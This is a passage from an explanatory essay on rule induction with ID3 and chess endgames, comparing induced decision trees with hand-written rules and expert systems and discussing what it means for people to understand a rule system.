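Search is slow because the number of positions multiplies with each ply. In the two-ply problem, Black has up to 16 moves (eight with the king and eight with the knight) and White has up to 22 replies (14 with the rook and eight with the king), giving as many as 352 positions to examine. Minimax can often stop early, since one safe move proves that Black is not lost, but to confirm a loss it has to find an answer to every Black move.

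A decision tree classifies a position without trying out moves. The program computes the root attribute from the current position, follows the matching branch, and computes the next attribute only when it gets there. In the example with the rook on e1, one attribute might be whether the rook is giving check with the knight directly behind the king. If so, the next might be whether the king can step to a square that protects the knight. Two such tests could replace a search through six king moves and White's replies to each.

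The program computes only the attributes on the path that a position takes through the tree. The second tree had 83 nodes. If every test had two outcomes, 41 of these were tests and 42 were leaves, and a position in a balanced tree of that size reaches a leaf after five or six tests. The tree's speed therefore depends much more on the length of a typical position's path than on the tree's total size.

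Much of the searching is done before training instead of when the program runs, because ID3 needs the correct class of each training position. Four different pieces can occupy different squares of a chessboard in about 15.2 million ways. Rotations and reflections reduce this to about 1.9 million, some of which are illegal. At 285 milliseconds each, minimax would need about six days to label them all for the three-ply problem. Working backwards from finished games, the usual way to build such tables, is much quicker. The computer labels the positions only once, so a fast tree saves time overall if a program consults it often enough.

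ID3 also doesn't account for how long an attribute takes to compute, so it will put a slow test ahead of a quick one that is slightly less informative. The speed of Quinlan's trees was a by-product of looking for short ones, and there may well have been faster trees over the same attributes. By contrast, DeepMind's AlphaDev program later found fast sorting routines by searching for fast code directly.

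### Better attributes, smaller trees

Both two-ply trees came from the same algorithm and the same positions. They differed in the attributes that Quinlan gave ID3.

| | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Attributes | 25 | 23 |
| Distinct descriptions of positions | just under 30,000 | 428 |
| Nodes in the tree | 334 | 83 |
| Time per position (milliseconds) | 1.37 | 0.96 |

The number of attributes hardly changed, but the number of distinct descriptions fell by a factor of about 70. A typical description covered tens of positions with the first set and thousands with the second. The 428 combinations that occur are a tiny fraction of those possible, since 23 attributes would allow more than eight million even if each had only two values.

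Good attributes ignore differences that don't affect the result. For example, the exact distance between the rook and the black king usually matters less than whether the rook attacks the king along an open line. An attribute that records the attack groups positions with the same outcome from the start, whereas one that records the distance splits them into many groups that ID3 has to reassemble with extra branches.

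The second tree was a quarter of the size of the first but only 30 percent faster. This is roughly the expected gain, since reducing a balanced two-way tree to a quarter of its size shortens each path by only two tests. The attributes in the two sets may also have taken different amounts of time to compute.

The improvement came from Quinlan, who spent months devising attributes for these problems. The timings don't include that work. His chess knowledge therefore went into the induced program as well as the hand-written one, and ID3 automated only the ordering and combining of the tests.

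### Exact answers from faulty attributes

Quinlan observed that an induced tree can classify every position correctly even if the programs that compute its attributes contain bugs. The attributes must be consistent, so that the same position always gets the same values, and they must separate the classes, so that no lost position has the same description as one that is not lost. If both conditions hold for every position, a tree that classifies every description correctly also classifies every position correctly, regardless of the attributes' names or what the programmer meant them to measure.

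The small rook problem from earlier shows how this can happen. In that problem, the black king can capture the rook if it is next to the rook and the white king does not protect the rook. Suppose the programmer numbers the squares from 1 to 64, row by row, and counts the rook as protected if its square number differs from the white king's by 1, 7, 8 or 9. Square h4 is then 32 and a5 is 33, so the program will report that a white king on h4 protects a rook on a5, although they are on opposite edges of the board.

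Now put the black king on b5, where it can capture the rook on a5. Its description is "next to the rook, rook protected", the same as that of many positions where the rook really is protected and the king cannot capture it. ID3 finds a clash, and no correct tree is possible with these two attributes. But if there is a third attribute that records whether the white king and the rook are on opposite edge files, ID3 can use it to separate the two groups. The tree then classifies every position correctly, and one of its paths reads:

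```
if the black king is next to the rook
and the white king protects the rook
and the white king and the rook are on opposite edge files
then capture is possible
```

This makes no sense as a statement about chess, because a king may never capture a protected piece, and a white king on the opposite edge doesn't protect the rook anyway. The third test cancels the mistake in the second, so checking only the program's answers would reveal no error, but someone who learned the rules of capture from the tree would learn a false one.

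A program's correct output is therefore evidence about its answers but not about the reasons written in its rules. Anyone who also wants to rely on those reasons has to check that each attribute measures what its name describes. The swapped codes for lodging in the soybean data raise the same problem.

Repairing a harmless bug can also introduce errors. If an algorithm has learned from a reversed code like that one, and a programmer corrects the code without inducing new rules, a program that was correct will give wrong results.

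Quinlan's guarantee also depends on checking every position. In a sample of patients or plants, a faulty attribute might separate the classes perfectly in the training cases and then make the program misclassify a case outside the sample. Shapiro credits Quinlan with proving that the error of an induced description is small, within a bound that depends only on the size of the training set.

Later work qualified the claim of exactness even for the chess ending. Verhoef and Wesselius (1987) re-examined Quinlan's two-ply work, defined some of his attributes more precisely, found that some were occasionally irrelevant, and corrected errors in his decision tree. They also offered a classification that was decisive for every two-ply position, which suggests they thought his was not. The program Quinlan timed may not have contained these errors, because an attribute described loosely in words can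 be defined exactly in code, and a printed tree can differ from the one that ran. But a program rebuilt from the published description might not have been exact.

### What the timings can support

The induced program used tests where the hand-written program used search, so the timings cannot separate the benefit of induction from that of replacing search with tests. A hand-written tree over the same 23 attributes might have been just as fast, and ID3's contribution may have been to find a correct tree at all.

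There is some reason to think that people would have struggled to write a program for Quinlan's problem by hand. Shapiro reports that the complete table for a simpler ending, king and pawn against king, showed some hand-written programs to be inaccurate. The chess masters he consulted thought that nobody could ever write a complete set of rules for king and pawn against king and rook. But Quinlan's problem involved a different ending, and no team of programmers had tried to solve it using his attributes.

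Quinlan wrote both programs and knew the ending well, so he could bring the same knowledge to each, which removes one common source of unfairness. But he had also designed ID3, and he replaced his first set of attributes with a much better one. A programmer with a stake in the specialized search might have found similar savings there. An improvement of one third would have made the search as fast as the tree at two ply. At three ply, it would have had to become five times as fast, so that result is much less likely to depend on how hard Quinlan worked on the search.

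Random positions also differ from those in chess games, where some patterns occur far more often. A tree's average time depends on which paths those patterns take, and minimax's average time depends on how often it stops early. The ratios could therefore be higher or lower in a real game.

The absolute times come from computers of around 1980, and even the ratios may not hold on later ones. Quinlan's look-up table occupied 67,700 words, a few hundred kilobytes at the word lengths then common. That much memory was expensive then and is very cheap now, so a programmer who wanted only the answers to this ending would probably store the table today. The tree's advantage over search depends less on the hardware, because even a faster processor has to examine more positions with every extra ply.

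## Development effort and where it moves

Quinlan timed finished programs, but Michie also reported the effort of building them. For the three-ply problem, ID3 derived a tree from 715 training positions with 49 attributes in 34 seconds of computing, while Quinlan took months to write the search by hand. The 34 seconds exclude the months he worked on the attributes, so the difference in total effort may be quite small.

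Quinlan's three-ply tree had 177 nodes, of which 84 were tests and 93 were endpoints, so it amounts to 93 rules if each path counts as one. Shapiro gave a rate of one debugged rule per person per day, without a source. At that rate, one person would need over four months to write 93 rules. Most business systems of the period were probably not much bigger. *Expert systems in UK business*, a survey of installed systems, put the typical effort before maintenance at three person-months to two person-years, which is enough time to write roughly 60 to 500 rules at the same rate.

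### Why cases are easier than rules

Experts classify individual cases every day at work, but a rule they write has to be right for every case it will ever match, including some that look similar but need a different answer. If a condition is missing, this becomes apparent only when the rule gets a case wrong.

Michie and Shapiro thought experts had lost access to much of what they know. Compton and Jansen drew a different explanation from the trouble of maintaining GARVAN-ES1, a program that interpreted thyroid tests in Sydney. In their view, experts always justify a decision rather than report how they reached it, and the justification depends on the context. For example, a doctor might tell a student that a patient has pneumonia and not bronchitis because there is a shadow on the X-ray. That is a good reason to choose between those two diseases, but a tumour can also cast a shadow. If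 an engineer writes down "shadow, therefore pneumonia" as a general rule, the rule is false even though the doctor's answer was correct. On this view, people can still write rules by hand, as long as they do it with the cases in front of them.

### The work induction leaves to people

Induction saves people from writing rules, but they still have to choose the attributes, collect and label the examples, and check the result. Langley and Simon (1995), in *Applications of Machine Learning and Rule Induction*, reviewed industrial and scientific projects and found that the search for good attributes was central to most of them. For instance, astronomers classifying faint objects in a sky survey first got poor results from a decision tree. They and the programmers then derived more attributes from the existing ones, and accuracy rose to 94 percent, above the level the astronomers needed.

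Interviews can be part of this work. At Enichem, an Italian chemical company, researchers first interviewed an expert and wrote rules by hand for diagnosing faults in motor pumps. In the process, they learned where on the pump he measured vibrations and how he analysed them. They later induced new rules from 209 examples he had labelled, using his knowledge of causes to steer the algorithm towards rules he would accept. The induced rules were more accurate and replaced the handwritten ones, but they relied on some of the effort that had gone into the earlier system.

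The effort needed to collect examples varies widely. American Express UK had records of earlier borrowers, so nobody had to label examples, and a team produced a working tree for borderline credit applications in less than a week. At an American printing plant, researchers wanted to know why grooves formed on the printing cylinders. They needed measurements from good runs as well as bad ones, but the technicians saw no point in recording data from a machine that was working well, and persuading them took considerable effort.

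The expert also has to check the rules. Michie describes a cycle in which the program displays its current rules and the expert asks whether they make sense and whether she can check them mentally. If she dislikes a rule, she can edit it, but more often she supplies new examples and reruns the algorithm. Customer complaints after installation start another round. Michie's Edinburgh laboratory had adopted this method for all its systems, so even its strongest advocates were using a good deal of expert time.

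### Repairing rules after installation

Langley and Simon estimate that maintenance makes up about half the lifetime cost of an expert system. This includes correcting mistakes in the original rules and updating the rules when the task changes. XCON, which Digital Equipment Corporation used to configure computers, grew to 6,200 rules in seven years, and about half of them changed every year. If each change took one person a day, the changes would have occupied about 12 people full time.

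When a hand-written rule fails, someone who can read it may be able to repair it by changing one condition. But other rules may depend on the old version, and in a large system nobody remembers all of them. With induced rules, the engineer adds the failed case to the examples and runs the algorithm again. This takes little computing, but ID3 discards the old tree and builds a new one, so any edits made by hand are lost unless the examples are enough to reproduce them.

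The new tree may also look unfamiliar. Bloomfield noted in *Capturing Expertise by Rule Induction* that a single extra example could make Expert-Ease produce a substantially different rule, with tests on attributes that the old one ignored. A computer can quickly retest the new tree on stored cases, but an expert who approved the old tree by reading it has to read the new one from the beginning.

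New examples may not be enough when the task changes. A steelworks at Jesenice in Slovenia had failed to get rules from its chemist by interview, so it induced a tree from his decisions about the emulsion that cools and lubricates the rolling mill. The tree worked until the plant changed the emulsion and its supplier. Staff tried and failed to adapt the tree by hand. They then collected new decisions from the chemist and induced another tree, but got a satisfactory one only after working out new attributes with him.

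### Ripple-down rules

Compton and Jansen's answer to the maintenance problem was a hand-written system called ripple-down rules, in which an expert corrects a wrong conclusion by adding an exception to the rule that produced it. Suppose a laboratory program reports a probable underactive thyroid whenever thyroid-stimulating hormone (TSH) is high. A pathologist then sees the report for a patient who already takes thyroxine, the standard treatment, and thinks it should say that the dose may be too low. She points to the feature that makes this patient different, and the rule becomes:

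```
if TSH is high then
    report a probable underactive thyroid
    except if the patient takes thyroxine then
        report that the dose may be too low
```

The exception can affect only cases that the original rule would have caught, so she doesn't have to think about the rest of the system. She also doesn't have to state a general truth about thyroxine. The drawback is repetition, because an exception under one rule doesn't apply to another rule that needs it too.

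*Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules*, an appendix to a book on the method, describes systems built with it. PEIRS, a program that wrote comments on laboratory results at St Vincent's Hospital in Sydney from 1991 to 1995, reached about 2,000 rules. A trainee pathologist wrote them, adding all but about 200 after the program had gone into routine use. A later system grew to 3,000 rules in eight years. Its users spent about 28 hours adding rules in the first year and about 10 hours or less in each later year, for a total of at most about 100 hours, or two minutes per rule. At one rule a day, one person would need 12 years to write 3,000 rules.

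The difference is much too large to explain by doubts about Shapiro's estimate, but the two figures measure different things. The two minutes leave out the time a pathologist spends reading the report, seeing that it is wrong and usually identifying the reason, because those steps are part of her ordinary job. They also leave out the training, any starter rules the supplier wrote, and the work of connecting the program to the laboratory's computers, which is described in the appendix as a major issue. Paul Compton had a small shareholding in Pacific Knowledge Systems, which sold the later systems, and some of the figures come from the company's website.

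Even with those qualifications, the figures are strong evidence that writing rules by hand need not be slow. The slow part is getting an expert to state rules in advance, without actual cases to look at. Laboratory reports suit the method well, since a specialist reads them anyway and can correct a bad comment before it does harm. Chess endings are a harder test, because the reason an answer is wrong may lie several moves ahead.

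Hand-written exceptions may also hold up better when conditions change. IBM researchers compared a version of ripple-down rules with a decision tree and a statistical model for cleaning up Indian street addresses. All three did about equally well on addresses from the area the training data came from, but the rules did much better on addresses from the whole of India. The appendix suggests that the people who wrote the rules knew what an address should look like, while the learning methods had only the local statistics.

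In the same process, a language model could draft rules or attributes for an expert to correct. If Compton and Jansen are right, the expert should judge the draft by its answers to particular cases, because a list of general statements can look fine and still be wrong. Any estimate of the time saved should subtract the time she spends on corrections, including those needed only after the rules are in use.

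### Claims from industry

By the mid-1980s companies were reporting large benefits from induced rules. Langley and Simon collected these examples:

| System | Size | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| British Petroleum, design of vessels that separate gas from oil | 1,600 examples, some 2,500 rules in 25 sets | Ten minutes for a task that took experts over a day |
| American Express UK, borderline credit applications | 1,014 cases, about 20 nodes | 70% of predictions correct, against at most 50% for loan officers |
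| Westinghouse, quality of nuclear fuel pellets | not stated | Over $10 million a year in extra business |
| Hartford Steam Boiler, faults in transformers | 27 sets of rules | Agreement with the expert in 855 of 859 cases |

Most of these results provide little information about development effort. BP's program was in use at four sites by 1987 and saved its engineers a great deal of time, but a hand-written program that gave the same answers would have saved just as much. Of the eight working systems that Langley and Simon describe at length, only the one at American Express has a reported development time.

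At Shapiro's rate, BP's 2,500 rules would have taken ten person-years to write by hand. That probably overstates the saving, because an expert would probably need fewer rules for the same job. BP reported more rules than examples, which is odd because each example ends up on only one path through a tree. Some examples may have served in several of the 25 sets, or BP may have counted branches that no example reached. Expert-Ease also produced more rules than examples, 48 from 42, when an engineer used it to diagnose faults in a space shuttle pump.

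Most of the figures also came from people with an interest in the outcome. Langley and Simon took the American Express results from Michie, and they learned of many other systems through personal communications from Attar Software, Novacast and other firms that built such systems for clients. They set out to describe successes, and a company that gives up on an induced system has little reason to tell anyone. The reports show that induction could produce useful programs in many industries, but not how often it failed or how much labour it usually saved.

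### Bloomfield's objections and the reply

Brian Bloomfield of the Open University doubted that induction had removed the bottleneck. He asked why experts who cannot explain their decisions should be any better at choosing a training set. A random selection of cases is not enough, because the set has to cover everything that matters in the expert's skill. Bratko and Michie pointed to the soybean experiment, in which induced rules outperformed the expert's own.

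The soybean result shows that experts can sometimes supply good enough examples, but not how to tell beforehand whether a particular set is good enough, which was the harder part of Bloomfield's question. Michie's own example of WILLARD, a program that forecast severe thunderstorms, illustrates this difficulty. Its developers used about 140 examples out of some nine million possible situations. The program compared well with the national forecasting centre over a number of test cases, but only such tests could have shown whether the 140 examples were the right ones.

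Bloomfield also objected that experts may leave out a relevant attribute or include an irrelevant one. He borrowed an example from another critic, John Fox, in which every patient in the training set has a different age. Age then identifies each patient, and so separates the diagnoses perfectly even if it has nothing to do with the disease. The same thing would have happened in ID3 if Quinlan's table of 14 Saturday mornings had included the date. Each date would have picked out one morning and left no uncertainty about its class, so the gain would have been the full 0.940 bits, against 0.246 for outlook. ID3 would have put the date at the root of the tree, which then could not have classified any later morning.

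Bratko and Michie answered that no other method can make up for missing attributes either, and that induction at least helps the expert see where they are missing. Later programs such as C4 could also detect irrelevant attributes, provided the training set was not too small. This works for age, because a larger set will include patients of the same age with different diagnoses. It works less well for an irrelevant attribute that happens to match the diagnosis in all the available records. An expert would immediately reject the date as an attribute, but might accept a more plausible one.

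Bloomfield also gave Expert-Ease ten points on a graph, labelled according to whether they lay on the line *Y* = *X*. People see the rule immediately, but Expert-Ease cut the graph into rectangles and labelled each one "yes" or "no". It could only compare *X* or *Y* with a fixed number, so it could not express the rule "*X* equals *Y*". Any rectangle that contains two points on the line, such as (3, 3) and (6, 6), also contains points off it, such as (3, 6). The tree would need ten separate "yes" regions to classify all 100 whole-number points from (1, 1) to (10, 10) correctly. It would need only one test if it had an added attribute for whether *X* equals *Y*.

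Bratko and Michie point out that hand-written rules have the same limit, which is true when the person writing them is restricted to the same comparisons. But people who write rules can usually add to the language as they go, and anyone who thought of the attribute "*X* equals *Y*" would already have solved the problem. Induction saves no work here because the only work is choosing the attribute. It saved much more in the chess endings, where Quinlan could name 49 useful attributes without knowing how to combine them.

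Bratko and Michie based their general case on experience. They wrote that in many cases induction had given far better results than interviews in speed, economy and accuracy when an engineer and an expert used it together. They gave no figures for speed or economy. Several of the applications they cited were in Michie's own papers, and Michie had a declared interest in the company that sold Expert-Ease. Bloomfield had only a toy problem and general arguments, and described no project in which induction had failed.

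The later projects support each side on a different point. The steelworks and the sky survey both got good rules by induction after attempts to write them by hand had failed, as Bratko and Michie would have expected. Both also needed experts to help devise new attributes partway through, which fits Bloomfield's advice to involve experts early. Some enthusiasts had wanted to induce rules directly from records and consult experts only near the end.

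Bratko and Michie left some of Bloomfield's objections unanswered, including one about users of the finished program. Users have to decide what value each attribute takes in a new case, and two of them may describe the same odd case differently. People tend to make an ambiguous observation fit the pattern they expect. An expert may notice that a case falls outside what the rules were meant for, but a beginner may choose the nearest available value and get a confident answer. Bloomfield therefore thought that users below a certain level of expertise should treat induced rules with caution. This would limit the saving in experts' time, since one purpose of such a program is to let less expert people do the work.

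## What it means to understand a rule system

Bloomfield worried about inexpert users, but even experts can have trouble understanding the rules themselves. Two chess programs of the 1970s and 1980s, one a table of 48 rules and the other a decision tree that ID3 had induced, gave the right answer in every position, yet people who read their rules could not understand them.

Anyone could print either program's rules, and a patient reader could probably have worked through them for a single position. The readers lacked some other kind of understanding. The word "understanding" covers several abilities, and people often have some of them without the others.

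### Five kinds of understanding

A person might claim to understand a rule system on any of these grounds:

- **Visibility:** the person can see the rules.
- **Legibility:** the person knows what each rule tests and what it concludes.
- **Mental application:** the person can apply the whole system to a new case without a computer.
- **Justification:** the person can say why the answers are right.
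- **Improvement:** the person does the task better after reading the rules.

A simple rule can meet all five. In the ending of king and pawn against king, White wins if the pawn safely reaches the far side of the board and becomes a queen. Suppose nothing stands in the pawn's way, the white king is too far away to help, and Black is to move. The black king stops the pawn if it is at most one move further from the queening square than the pawn. A pawn on b5 needs three moves to reach b8. A black king on f5 needs four, so it can capture the new queen as soon as it appears. A black king on g5 needs five, so it arrives too late.

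A player can read this rule and apply it by counting squares. The reason it works is easy to state. Black moves first, so the king can take one more move than the pawn and still catch it. A beginner who learns the rule should play the ending better.

Longer texts and programs usually meet only some of the conditions. Shapiro describes a textbook account of this ending as lucid, and complete for a human player, although it does not contain enough information to specify correct play. Reading the book can still improve a player's chess. A program can have a rule for every case but contain nothing that a player could learn from.

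### Beal's 48 rules

In 1977 Beal, a computer-chess researcher at Queen Mary College in London, produced a table of 48 rules that decides whether a position with king and pawn against king is won or drawn. It does not choose moves or give the number of moves to a win. Shapiro called the program correct and exceptionally fast and compact, but "completely opaque to human inspection".

That is a judgment rather than a measurement, because Shapiro names no readers and no task that they failed. Few people may have tried to read the table, since the references in Marsland's chapter on computer chess list Beal's report as privately circulated.

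Anyone can confirm that the 48 rules are correct by comparing their answers with a complete list of positions, but the comparison gives no justification for any individual rule. Van Emden and Vellino's *From Chinese Room to Human Window* mentions such a list, with 98,304 entries, which Clarke reported in the same year. A formal proof might be no more helpful to a player. Beal and Clarke later wrote a paper on "provably correct" algorithms for the ending, and a reader could follow a proof that a set of rules covers every case without learning anything to use at the board.

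People have also solved this ending in a way that is easy to follow, so the opacity does not come from the ending itself. Niblett's Edinburgh doctoral thesis, *Validation of Machine-Oriented Strategies in Chess Endgames* (1982), presents a strategy for the ending and proves it correct. The strategy is a hierarchy, with general questions at the top and details below. In the English version that Shapiro prints, the player first checks whether the pawn can run to the far side without help from its king. If it can't, the player checks whether the pawn is on the edge of the board. If it isn't, the next step depends on how far the pawn has advanced.

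Writing rules by hand does not guarantee this sort of clarity. Niblett also worked on strategies for king and rook against king and knight, the ending Quinlan used. Ivan Bratko had written a strategy for the knight's side that made mistakes. He then wrote another, which Niblett showed was also incorrect. Niblett found that trying to make such a strategy correct led to a system that was hard to modify and "conceptually opaque".

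### The "total blackout"

The induced tree is better known than Beal's table because of a remark by Michie. ID3 had derived a correct and efficient tree for a chess ending from a complete set of positions, but chess experts could not understand it at all. Michie said the tree was not a large obscure structure with a few glimmers of sense, "but just a total blackout". Quinlan, who repeated the remark in 1991, agreed with him that such a tree did not count as knowledge. Gaines quotes Quinlan in *Structured and Unstructured Induction with EDAGs*.

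The quotation does not name the ending. It could be rook against knight, for which Quinlan's better two-ply tree had 83 nodes, or king and pawn against king and rook. Michie describes a tree for the second ending, also with 83 nodes, in *Problem Decomposition and the Learning of Skills* and calls it "an end-game theory for Martians". A typical path through such a tree is short, so an expert with a printed copy could probably have classified a position by hand. The experts presumably knew what many of the individual tests meant, since the attributes described features of a chess position, but they could not see why those tests, in that order, gave the right answer.

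The remark leaves out how many experts looked at the tree, for how long, and what they were asked to do with it. The experts' own ideas about the ending may also have been a cause, besides the form of the rules. Niblett found that even in simple endings people almost never play optimally and often play incorrectly. If the experts' ideas were incomplete or wrong, a correct rule might not have matched anything they knew.

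| | Beal's table | The "blackout" tree |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Yes | Yes |
| Legibility | Doubtful | Probably, test by test |
| Mental application | Unlikely with 48 rules to remember | Perhaps one position at a time, with the tree in hand |
| Justification | No | No |
| Improvement | No test reported | No test reported |

### The human window

Michie's general account of why people can follow some correct programs and not others began with a look-up table for a chess endgame. *Human Window on the World* (Michie, 1985) describes a program that Kenneth Thompson of Bell Laboratories showed at a conference in Toronto in 1977. Thompson had used a computer to work out and store the moves for all of the roughly four million positions of king and queen against king and rook.

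The side with the queen can win from nearly every position, and masters can ordinarily do it against any human opponent. According to Michie, whom van Emden and Vellino quote, two masters tried to win with the queen against the table's defence at Toronto, and both repeatedly failed. They were Hans Berliner, a former world correspondence champion, and Lawrence Day, the Canadian champion. They wanted to know the main ideas behind the defence, but Thompson could not tell them because the table contained only moves.

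Using the table takes almost no calculation. A person could look up any position in a printed copy, although at 400 entries to a page it would run to 10,000 pages. The opposite approach is a short program that contains only the rules of chess and searches every line of play to the end. A person can easily check that the program is correct, but nobody can carry out its search mentally. In van Emden and Vellino's terms, the table is human-executable but not human-intelligible, and the search program is the reverse.

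Other programs fall between the search and the table in how much memory and calculation they use. Some pair a whole class of positions with a move. Others pair a class of positions with a goal, such as driving the enemy king to the edge of the board, and search only far enough to reach it. Michie's "human window" is the part of this range where a program needs little enough memory and calculation that a person can both understand and execute it. If a programmer divided the ending into a very large number of small goals, the program would fall outside the window, because a person could understand each goal but could not keep track of them all.

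Van Emden and Vellino add an economic argument. Programmers can speed up a slow search by storing results and shrink a large table by compressing it, but each further saving costs more than the last. The cheapest computer that could play the ending would therefore run a program from the middle of the range between search and table, where programs use concepts. They admit this holds only in an idealized market, since any real computer has room for the whole table.

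The argument also makes rule systems in the middle of the range seem easier for people to understand than they are. Quinlan's better tree was both fast and small. If it was the tree that baffled the experts, or resembled it, then even a system that balances memory and calculation well is understandable only to people who recognize its concepts.

Shapiro called a representation "brain-compatible" only if a person could both understand it and check it by applying it mentally to any example. He thought that some programs of the early 1980s failed the first requirement and almost all failed the second. From the chess trees that his experts accepted, he concluded that people can process a decision tree if it is linear and has no more than about seven tests. In a linear tree, each test settles the case on one branch and leads to the next test on the other, so the reader never has more than one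 unfinished line to follow. A linear tree of seven yes-or-no tests has eight endpoints, while a full tree seven tests deep has 127 tests and 128 endpoints.

The figure of seven came from looking at successful trees, not from testing people on longer and longer trees until they failed. It is a reasonable guide for designing rules, but weak evidence of the limit of human ability.

### Weak, strong and ultra-strong learning

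*Survey of explainable machine learning with visual and granular methods beyond quasi-explanations* (2020) summarizes three criteria for machine learning that Michie proposed in 1988. A program meets the weak criterion if its predictions become more accurate with more data. It meets the strong criterion if it also provides what it has learned in symbolic form. It meets the ultra-strong criterion if it also teaches people what it has learned, so that they perform better than they would after studying the training data alone.

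The "blackout" tree meets the strong criterion, which requires little more than that the rules be visible. It would meet the ultra-strong criterion only if people classified positions better after reading it, and the experts' reaction makes that unlikely. The soybean rules are more promising. Gaines notes that the expert used some of them in teaching, but that few other projects have had such a result. Their use in teaching still does not meet the ultra-strong criterion, which requires measuring how well people diagnose plants with and without the rules.

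Stephen Muggleton and colleagues turned the idea into something that an experimenter can measure. By their definition, which the 2020 survey reproduces, the comprehensibility of a program *P* for a population *S* is the average accuracy with which people from *S* can use *P* to classify new cases, after studying it briefly and without looking at it again. If *n* people each classify *m* new cases, and person *i* gets *c*ᵢ of them right, the estimate is

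$$C(S,P) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{c_i}{m}$$

They also defined inspection time, the average time that people spend studying the program before they use it.

The score means little without a baseline. White wins in 62 percent of the positions in Shapiro's ending with king and pawn against king and rook, so a person who had learned nothing could score about 0.62 by always answering "won". If ten people classified 20 random positions each and got 150 of the 200 right, their score of 0.75 would be only modestly better. The ultra-strong criterion has its own baseline, the accuracy of people who saw only the training examples, and a program can beat that baseline even if people would learn more from a good textbook.

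The definition mainly measures how well people can apply rules in their heads, so it also tests memory. Few people could memorize 48 rules after studying them briefly, so Beal's table would probably score close to the baseline. With the table in front of them, the same people might get nearly every position right, though slowly. Neither score would show whether they knew why the rules worked. An experimenter would have to test that separately, for instance by changing a rule and asking which positions the table would now get wrong.

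Comprehensibility in this sense also depends on the reader. A strong chess player and a beginner could score very differently with the same rules. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), which recommends the ultra-strong criterion as a central aim for programs that do science, similarly notes that different scientists may need different explanations.

### Counting nodes and conditions

Tests on people are slow and expensive, so most researchers have used size as a substitute. They count the nodes in a tree or the conditions in a set of rules and assume that smaller systems are easier to understand.

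Michie cites some direct evidence for this. People sorted drawings of toy trains into eastbound and westbound using rules such as "if a train has a car with a peaked roof, it is eastbound". Michie and others measured a rule's size by writing it as a logic program and counting the symbols. In experiments that were still in progress, Hayes Michie found that a rule's size broadly matched both how complex people ranked it and how long they took to sort trains with it. The times are more useful than the rankings because they come from people using the rules instead of giving opinions about them.

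Gaines shows how much length can depend on the form of the rules. He took one of Quinlan's smaller problems about rook against knight, with 647 cases and seven attributes, and wrote the same solution in several ways. ID3's tree has 20 endpoints. As separate if-then rules, the solution takes 15 rules with 45 conditions. Gaines's own program, Induct, started from a default answer and listed the exceptions, which took only seven conditions:

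```
Black is safe
except if the black king, rook and knight are in line
      and the rook bears on the black king
      and the rook bears on the knight
      and (the black king is at distance 3 from the knight
           or the white king is at distance 1 from the knight)
      and (the black king is at distance 2 or 3 from the rook
           or the white king is at distance 1 from the rook)
then Black is lost
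```

The reasons are easy to see in this form. The rook attacks the king and the knight along one line. A distant black king cannot protect the knight, and protection does not help if the white king is next to the knight, because the white king guards the rook when it captures. The last pair of conditions covers Black's other defence, which is to capture the rook with an adjacent king. This fails if the white king protects the rook. The 15 separate rules contain the same information but scatter it, so a reader would have to notice that every rule for a loss begins with the same three conditions. Gaines argued that the short version is easier to understand, which seems right, though he did not test it on readers.

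Size is a much worse guide when two programs use different concepts. The unstructured tree for king and pawn against king and rook has 83 nodes by Michie's count. Shapiro's solution to the same problem, which he divided into small named subproblems, has 122 nodes according to Gaines. Chess players could follow Shapiro's version, even though the "theory for Martians" is smaller. They did not have to take in all 122 nodes at once, because each of its nine trees tests between four and seven attributes and most of the trees answer a question that already makes sense to a player.

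A single condition can also hide a lot of computation. "The pawn can run" is one test in the strategy for king and pawn against king. According to Shapiro, a computer would have to look nine ply ahead and examine up to 30,000 positions to settle it by simple search. The test is one item to remember for a player who knows the idea but as obscure as any of Beal's rules for someone who doesn't, and counting conditions does not capture this difference.

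The problem of illegal chess positions, which Michie also discusses, shows that attributes can help the algorithm more than the reader. A program had to learn which arrangements of a white king, a white rook and a black king are illegal, given only six numbers for the files and ranks of the three pieces. Decision trees trained on 700 cases were right 67 percent of the time, no better than always answering "legal". Michie and Bain then added 15 new attributes, the differences between each pair of numbers, and accuracy rose to about 98 percent. But each tree was still what Michie called a bulky and opaque structure, with 40 to 50 nodes.

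Some of the 15 differences have an obvious meaning. If the rook's file minus the black king's file is zero, the two pieces are on the same file and the rook may be giving check. But nine of the 15 subtract a rank from a file, which matches no idea a player would use here. A different kind of program, CIGOL, produced rules that Michie found short, clear and explicit, although the best of five sets was only 91 percent accurate. CIGOL had 100 training cases for each set, while the trees had 700, so the two cannot be fairly compared on accuracy.

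People can sometimes shorten a set of induced rules and also improve it. In a study of 55 drugs, an induction program produced 59 rules for predicting which of two compounds would be more active. Researchers picked out the most common features by hand and wrote seven "consensus rules". According to Michie, these were easier to understand. They were also right about 85 percent of the time in cross-validation, compared with about 67 percent for the rules and models produced by programs alone. If the researchers had seen rules based on all 55 drugs before they chose the features, the 85 percent is probably a little too high.

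The shortest rule that fits the data may not be the rule that produced them. In a public contest, the organizers sorted 20 toy trains by a rule of size 19, and the winning program found a different rule, of size 16, that also sorted all 20 correctly.

### Plausible rules and preferred explanations

Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2018), in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, collected nearly 3,000 judgments from 390 people of how plausible different rules were. They defined plausibility as how likely a user is to accept a rule as an explanation. People showed no strong preference for shorter rules, and in some subject areas they slightly preferred longer ones.

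People may expect an explanation to include a condition that the algorithm did not need. For example, the induced rule for purple seed stain does not mention colour. Adding it would make the rule longer and no more accurate on the test cases, but most readers would probably find the rule more convincing.

However, extra conditions do not always make a rule more convincing. Fürnkranz and colleagues discuss the weak evidence effect, in which a weak argument for a conclusion makes people believe the conclusion less than they would with no argument. A rule with one strong condition may therefore become less credible when the program adds a weak one, even if the weak condition supports the conclusion.

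Shapiro also asked a single expert for a preference. His chess program could explain a decision in three forms: a log of every question and answer in the order the program reached them, a rearranged version that put reasons before conclusions, and a condensed version that left out any test that did not affect the result. He showed all three for one position to Danny Kopec, a chess master who had helped debug the rules. Kopec liked the condensed version best and the log least, and thought the condensed version would be fully adequate for an expert.

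Kopec's preference for brevity is consistent with the larger study, because he already knew the rules and wanted to know which of them had decided this position, whereas the 390 participants were judging whether to believe a general rule. Shapiro noted that a reader with a slightly different rule in mind might consider one of the missing tests important and find the condensed explanation incomplete. The condensed version was also no use for finding errors in the program, because it omitted the tests that might have gone wrong.

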